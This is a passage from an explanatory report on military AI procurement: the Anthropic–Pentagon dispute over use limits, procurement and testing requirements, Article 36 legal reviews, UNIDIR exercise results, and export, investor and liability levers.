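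Congress has the best claim to set the rules, but it has not yet set them, and the Pentagon has to sign contracts in the meantime. A supplier's limits are a reasonable stopgap if the buyer knows them before it pays and can buy from another supplier. Anthropic's two limits met the first condition, since they had been in its policy from the start.

### The price of refusing

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the full set of government measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the agreement's maximum value. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. More than 100 corporate customers contacted it about the measures, and a partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food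 and Drug Administration, a non-defence agency.

These estimates helped Anthropic's case in court, so the company had a reason to make them high, and Lin's injunction stopped most of the measures before anyone could test the estimates. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen. But other companies will notice that the Pentagon tried to take away far more than its own business with Anthropic. In the example of Alpha and Beta, the ministry rewarded companies that set no limits by giving them a contract. Under an order like Hegseth's, Alpha would also have lost any customer that worked for the ministry.

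Some of that pressure remains even though Lin ruled the wider ban unlawful. After the September decision, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). The surviving designation does not require this, but a contractor might find it cheaper to drop Claude than to prove that nobody had used it on a Pentagon project.

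Refusing also had benefits for Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers and 149 former judges filed briefs supporting the company. Other parts of the government kept working with it, and by April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, Anthropic's new model for cybersecurity. Four days after losing in Washington, the company signed the White House accord on AI safety alongside its competitors. Anthropic could withstand the dispute partly because most of its customers were outside the military. A start-up that sold only to the armed forces would probably have had to accept the Pentagon's terms.

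Companies may also conclude that negotiating quietly is safer, since OpenAI says it obtained similar limits and kept its contract. That would make the limits harder for outsiders to assess. In a brief to Lin, 38 people working in AI warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

Governments can learn little from the lawsuits or the contracts about how to restrain each other. The dispute was between the US government and an American company, and the US Constitution protects the company's right to criticise the government. A Chinese developer that refused the People's Liberation Army could not rely on the same protection. Chinese military planners also could not have treated Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare as an American commitment, because the Pentagon remained free to build autonomous weapons with another supplier's software.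 An agreement between the two countries would have to bind both governments and give each some way to check on the other, on networks where even Anthropic could not see what its model was doing.

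## Government purchasing as an incentive for responsible suppliers

The Pentagon used its buying power to press Anthropic to drop two limits on military use. A defence ministry can also use its buying power to make suppliers more careful, by buying only products that their makers can show are safe and lawful. According to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026), the Pentagon's requirements can become de facto rules outside military systems, because it buys more technology than any other part of the US government.

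In a SIPRI report, *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that a responsible buyer must question whether it needs an AI system, test suppliers' claims independently and make clear who is accountable for each decision. They drew on policy documents, interviews with officials and a closed workshop. The Canadian and Dutch defence ministries funded the work. Goussac and Boulanin found it hard to establish how governments apply their own principles when buying AI, so the report is more useful as a source of options for ministries than as a record of current practice.

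### What a buyer can ask for at each stage

A ministry first states its need. Goussac and Boulanin want officials to ask at this point whether a tool without AI would do the job, and whether the armed forces have the resources to use the AI version lawfully. Officials then turn the need into technical requirements, which have to express principles as numbers. A supplier can design and test for a rule that targeting software may mark no more than 1 civilian in 50 as a fighter on footage from the buyer's own border region, but it can do little with an instruction that the software must be "reliable". The SIPRI researchers recommend that ministries publish their acceptable error rates, test methods and documentation requirements, so that companies can build to them from the start instead of making costly changes later.

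A ministry choosing a supplier can exclude some products and reward others. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026), by Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, recommends making compliance with the laws of war a condition of entry, broken down into criteria officials can verify. Qualities such as explainability and ease of auditing would earn extra points.

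The weight a buyer gives to assurance, meaning evidence that a product is safe, lawful and does what its maker claims, can decide whether a careful supplier wins the contract. Suppose two products perform equally well. The cheaper one scores 9 out of 10 on price and 3 on assurance, while the careful supplier's scores 7 on price and 9 on assurance. The careful supplier is six points ahead on assurance and two behind on price, so it wins only if assurance counts for more than a third as much as price. It would lose if price carried 60% of the marks and assurance 10%, but win if the shares were 45% and 25%.

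AI is harder to test than most military equipment. An aircraft part generally behaves the same way under the same conditions, and engineers have refined their tests for such parts over decades. They can rarely prove mathematically that a machine-learning system will work, so they rely on simulations and field trials, which cover only some of the situations the system will face. If it fails, they may be unable to tell why. A ministry can ask for the supplier's test results, but Goussac and Boulanin argue that it also needs its own experts or a trusted outside evaluator.

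The contract determines what the supplier must prove and who bears the cost of failure. It can require error reports, documents for military lawyers, and repairs when a product falls short. Updates need particular attention because companies increasingly sell AI as a service and change it continuously, so the software in use a year later may differ from the version that passed the test.

Defence ministries could adapt terms from an AI contract clause that the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, put into effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that suppliers must disclose within seven days any material change that weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. The government can run its own automated tests and suspend use at any time. For targeting software, a ministry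 would want notice before the update, because forces could otherwise use a faulty version in combat for up to a week before the supplier disclosed the change.

Withdrawing a system from service also costs money, because someone has to delete data, keep the records that investigators may need and dispose of the old system safely. If the US government ends an order because the supplier failed to perform, the GSA clause limits what the supplier pays for removal to 25% of the order's value, or $1 million on a $4 million order.

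### Legal reviews and the problem of updates

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined it to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. They must decide whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

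The protocol does not define "new" or "weapon", so it is unclear when AI software needs a review. A ministry might decide that software that marks possible fighters on a screen needs no review because it doesn't fire anything, even though the marks influence whom soldiers attack. A ministry might also review only the first version and treat every later one as the same product.

Allenhöfer proposes repeating the review whenever a system's functions or qualities change beyond a set threshold. For the targeting software, the threshold might be a measurable rise in wrong labels or a new feature that ranks people as targets. The contract should oblige the supplier to take part in repeat reviews and make the changes the lawyers require. Otherwise, a ministry could discover a legal problem after paying for the software and have to pay again to fix it.

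Goussac and Boulanin also want reviews to start as early as possible. A lawyer who sees the design can ask for a screen that shows nearby civilians, while one who sees only the finished product may have to choose between approving it and cancelling the purchase. But a review binds the government that carries it out, and outsiders seldom see the result. A review's value as an incentive depends on whether suppliers believe the ministry would refuse a product it wants.

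### What participants chose in UNIDIR's exercise

UNIDIR tested buyers' priorities at its five regional consultations in 2025. State delegations, joined by selected people from outside government, played officials in a country facing an escalating conflict. In the scenario, they had two months to buy an electronic warfare system, a swarm of uncrewed surveillance vehicles and software to help commanders make decisions, including decisions to use force.

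UNIDIR offered ten assurance measures, and each participant voted for three per system. Because attendance varied, Afina converted the votes into percentages of each region's total. Each participant had three votes, so a measure that everyone in a region chose would score only 33%, and a score of 20% means that about 60% of the region's participants voted for it. The table gives the results for the decision-support software, leaving out two measures that scored below 5% in every region.

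| Measure (% of votes) | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 17.1 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Regular performance reviews | 10.9 | 12.6 | 16.1 | 14.8 | 8.8 |
| Independent outside review | 2.3 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| Buyer controls maintenance | 14.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 14.7 |
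| Full access to training and test information | 17.1 | 14.7 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |
| Technical means to investigate incidents | 7.0 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| Supplier ensures lasting reliability | 20.9 | 18.9 | 16.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Supplier discloses new weaknesses | 6.2 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |

About half of the participants in every region chose legal reviews. Opinions differed much more on who should maintain the software. Participants in Africa, West Asia and the Middle East often wanted to control maintenance themselves. Those in West Asia and the Middle East linked this to their reliance on government research agencies and to fears of foreign interference. Europeans and North Americans were more willing to bring in an outside reviewer.

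Priorities also varied by product. In West Asia and the Middle East, legal reviews got 3% of the votes for electronic warfare, 10.6% for the swarm and 17.6% for decision support. In Latin America and the Caribbean, lasting reliability got 29.2% for electronic warfare but 7.4% for decision support. People seem to have worried most about breakdowns when a system had a technical role, and more about law when it could influence a decision to kill.

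The regional comparisons are based on small groups. The Latin American percentages for decision support are consistent with 27 votes from nine people, so changing one vote would move a score by almost four points. Europe and North America had about ten voters, and Africa had more than 40. The table's figures for Europe and North America add up to only 93%, even with the omitted measures included, so at least one published number must be wrong. Afina writes that no region gave outside review a significant share for electronic warfare, but Europe and North America gave it 13.3%, the same share they gave reliability.

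The exercise was less realistic because the measures had no prices attached. Most of those who wanted full control of maintenance also said their countries lacked the people to do it. Some might have voted differently if they had been shown the cost of hiring and keeping those people.

### A small state buys targeting software

A country where herders carry rifles wants to buy the latest version of targeting software from a company with 60 employees. Its defence ministry has two engineers, one military lawyer and two months. The company says the software now marks fewer than 1 in 50 herders as fighters.

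The ministry can test that claim cheaply by filming volunteer herders with their rifles, in different places and weather, and running the footage through the software. If the true error rate were 1 in 50, the software would have only about a 5% chance of classifying 150 independent clips correctly, so a clean result would be good evidence for the company's claim. But even software with an error rate of 1 in 100 would usually make at least one mistake in 150 clips, so the ministry and the company should agree in advance how many mistakes count as failure, and use more clips if they can.

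Testing whether the software recognises real fighters is much harder, because the ministry has little footage of people it knows to be fighters. It can likewise check only part of the answer to each of its other questions.

| Question for the company | What the ministry can do | What it cannot easily check |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the software mistake herders for fighters? | Run the volunteer test | Whether the result holds amid smoke, jamming or enemy deception |
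| Where does the training footage come from? | Compare the listed places with its own terrain | Whether the list is complete |
| How did people label the footage? | Have its lawyer read the instructions | Whether the labellers followed them |
| What does each update change? | Repeat the volunteer test before installing it | Changes that the test does not reveal |
| Who can reach the system after delivery? | Limit and record outside connections | Whether a developer has hidden a way in |
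| Who pays if an error kills someone? | Write liability into the contract | Whether it could enforce a judgment abroad |

The checks in the middle column are enough to reject a bad product. If the company will not say where its footage comes from, or refuses the volunteer test, the ministry has learned something useful without an AI laboratory. The checks in the right-hand column require outside help. Several small states could share an evaluation team, which would also give them more bargaining power than any of them has alone. A company might refuse to open its training data to one small customer but agree when five are considering a purchase.

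A ministry with two engineers could keep the right to approve each update, leave the technical work to the company, and require the company to train local staff over several years. Taking over all maintenance at once would be a mistake for a ministry that small, but this arrangement gives it control over the decisions it is able to make.

### Buying rules in the United States, Britain and Ukraine

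US defence policy combines safeguards with pressure to move quickly. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing and senior officials' approval. A 2022 plan for responsible AI called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and remedies when a product cannot meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. Hegseth's January 2026 memo gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. In February, Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon releases artificial intelligence strategy* (2026) reported that the department had not yet published the wording. Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how the older safeguards fit the shorter timetables.

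The newest US defence guidance concerns political bias. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October with templates for buying language models that meet the administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Suppliers must provide enough information for officials to judge whether a model complies. A model that admits uncertainty would help an intelligence analyst, but these principles do not address how many civilians a targeting system may misidentify. The memo does show how to turn a principle into contract terms. Fifteen months after President Trump's order on the subject, buyers across the department had templates for requesting evidence and writing the results into contracts. The Pentagon could create similar templates for testing or legal reviews.

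Britain assigns responsibility for AI more clearly but ties it less closely to purchasing. Goussac and Boulanin wrote in February 2026 that a defence ministry directive applies to every project that includes AI, and that each command has a senior officer responsible for putting the principles into practice. In November 2025, the ministry began a trial of the AI Model Arena, which compares products against its own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Suppliers with better evidence of safety could gain from the comparison if buyers use the results.

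Britain's 2024 purchasing model limits digital programmes to three years and equipment programmes to five. Under the model, the armed forces should get a basic version quickly and improve it through use. The model adds expert scrutiny at the start of a programme but does not explain how buyers should apply the commitments on responsible AI. A project could therefore satisfy its AI officer even if the purchasing team scored bids mainly on price and speed.

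Ukraine has gone furthest in speeding up military purchasing. Its military units can order more than 1,000 products directly from an online marketplace run by the state initiative Brave1. Suppliers reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, but few details of it are public, and the government has said it does not intend to regulate defence AI. Units that use the products every day can quickly drop the ones that fail, but they are less likely to notice or report harm to civilians far from them.

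### Where purchasing falls short

Fast buying leaves less time to check suppliers' claims, and some of the staff who should check them are leaving. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the January memo, warns that Pentagon officials have gained more power to waive safeguards while retirements and job cuts shrink the purchasing workforce. Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* criticised a 2025 defence bill that would have reduced both testing requirements and the cost data that suppliers disclose. Buyers can move quickly and still be careful if they properly test a small, early version before moving to the next one. That requires enough staff to test every version, which costs more over time than a single test.

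Trade secrets limit what those staff can see. The US government most often buys AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Officials who want training data or military tests may have to negotiate for them. Participants in UNIDIR's exercise suggested giving confidential material to vetted reviewers, other government bodies or parliamentary committees.

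Dependence on a few suppliers weakens purchasing incentives, which work only if the buyer can go elsewhere. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System and licenses it to the US military, although taxpayers funded its development. They trace this arrangement to the late 1970s, when the government began to outsource more of its technical work in the hope that competition would cut costs. After the Cold War, suppliers merged into a few dominant firms and costs did not fall. A ministry that cannot replace a product cannot credibly threaten to stop paying for it, so it needs to secure its data in a usable format and keep a second supplier before it depends on the first.

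Tillipman (2026) argues more broadly in the Lawfare article *Military AI Policy by Contract* that purchasing is a poor substitute for law. A contract binds only its parties, and the public and legislators usually have no part in writing it. The US government can also end or change most contracts, and a supplier that objects must usually keep working and seek compensation later. Many AI deals reportedly use a more flexible type of agreement, in which the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated.

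Her argument is strongest against contracts meant to restrain the government. A ministry can enforce a testing requirement by withholding payment from a supplier, but a supplier has no comparable power to stop a ministry from misusing a product it has already received. Purchasing rules are therefore a sensible way to get safer software but do little to limit surveillance or autonomous weapons. Another article in Lawfare adds that limits set by legislation would survive a change of president. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a step toward such legislation in July, though the rules need more than a panel's approval to become law.

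Allenhöfer accepts that contracts cannot replace durable, uniform rules. She values purchasing as a stopgap and as a way to set more detailed requirements than general laws can. Legislators can require a targeting system to distinguish civilians from fighters, but they are unlikely to specify how many clips of herders a ministry should use to test it.

Suppliers also need to be able to report problems without fear. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests the September ruling against Anthropic may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If they also become reluctant to raise concerns privately, the Pentagon loses some of the evidence it needs.

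### Export licences, investors and liability

Governments can influence suppliers through export licences as well as purchases. The risk of prosecution for unlicensed sales gives companies a reason to screen foreign customers. German prosecutors investigated the spyware maker FinFisher over unlicensed sales to Turkey. The company became insolvent in 2022, and prosecutors charged four former managers in 2023. The case shows that export law can threaten a software company's survival, although the insolvency may have had other causes. A general-purpose model is harder to control because a licensing officer cannot easily tell which of its many uses a customer intends.

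A government that wants its suppliers to sell abroad may be slow to refuse them an export licence. Britain's purchasing model favours products that companies can export. Goussac and Boulanin cite a 2007 treaty that exempts some defence goods traded between Australia and the United States from the usual licensing rules.

Investors can make their money conditional on what a company produces. Norway's sovereign wealth fund excluded Hanwha Corporation, part of the same group as KAIST's partner, from its investments for producing cluster munitions. Hanwha moved that business into a separate company in 2020, probably partly because of investor pressure, but the business continued under another name. The Microsoft shareholders who raised concerns about misuse had less influence because they held only a tiny fraction of a company worth more than $3 trillion.

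Liability gives suppliers a financial reason to prevent harm, but military suppliers are often shielded from it. In 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers known to the contractor but not to the government. The rule encourages suppliers to disclose known flaws, but it also lets them avoid paying for the harm those flaws cause.

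Participants in UNIDIR's exercise warned that buyers in poorer countries may have no effective way to pursue a foreign supplier. A small ministry could reduce that risk by holding back part of the price. If it kept $1 million of a $5 million contract until the software had worked safely for a year, the supplier would have a reason to fix errors quickly, without the ministry first having to win a case in a foreign court.
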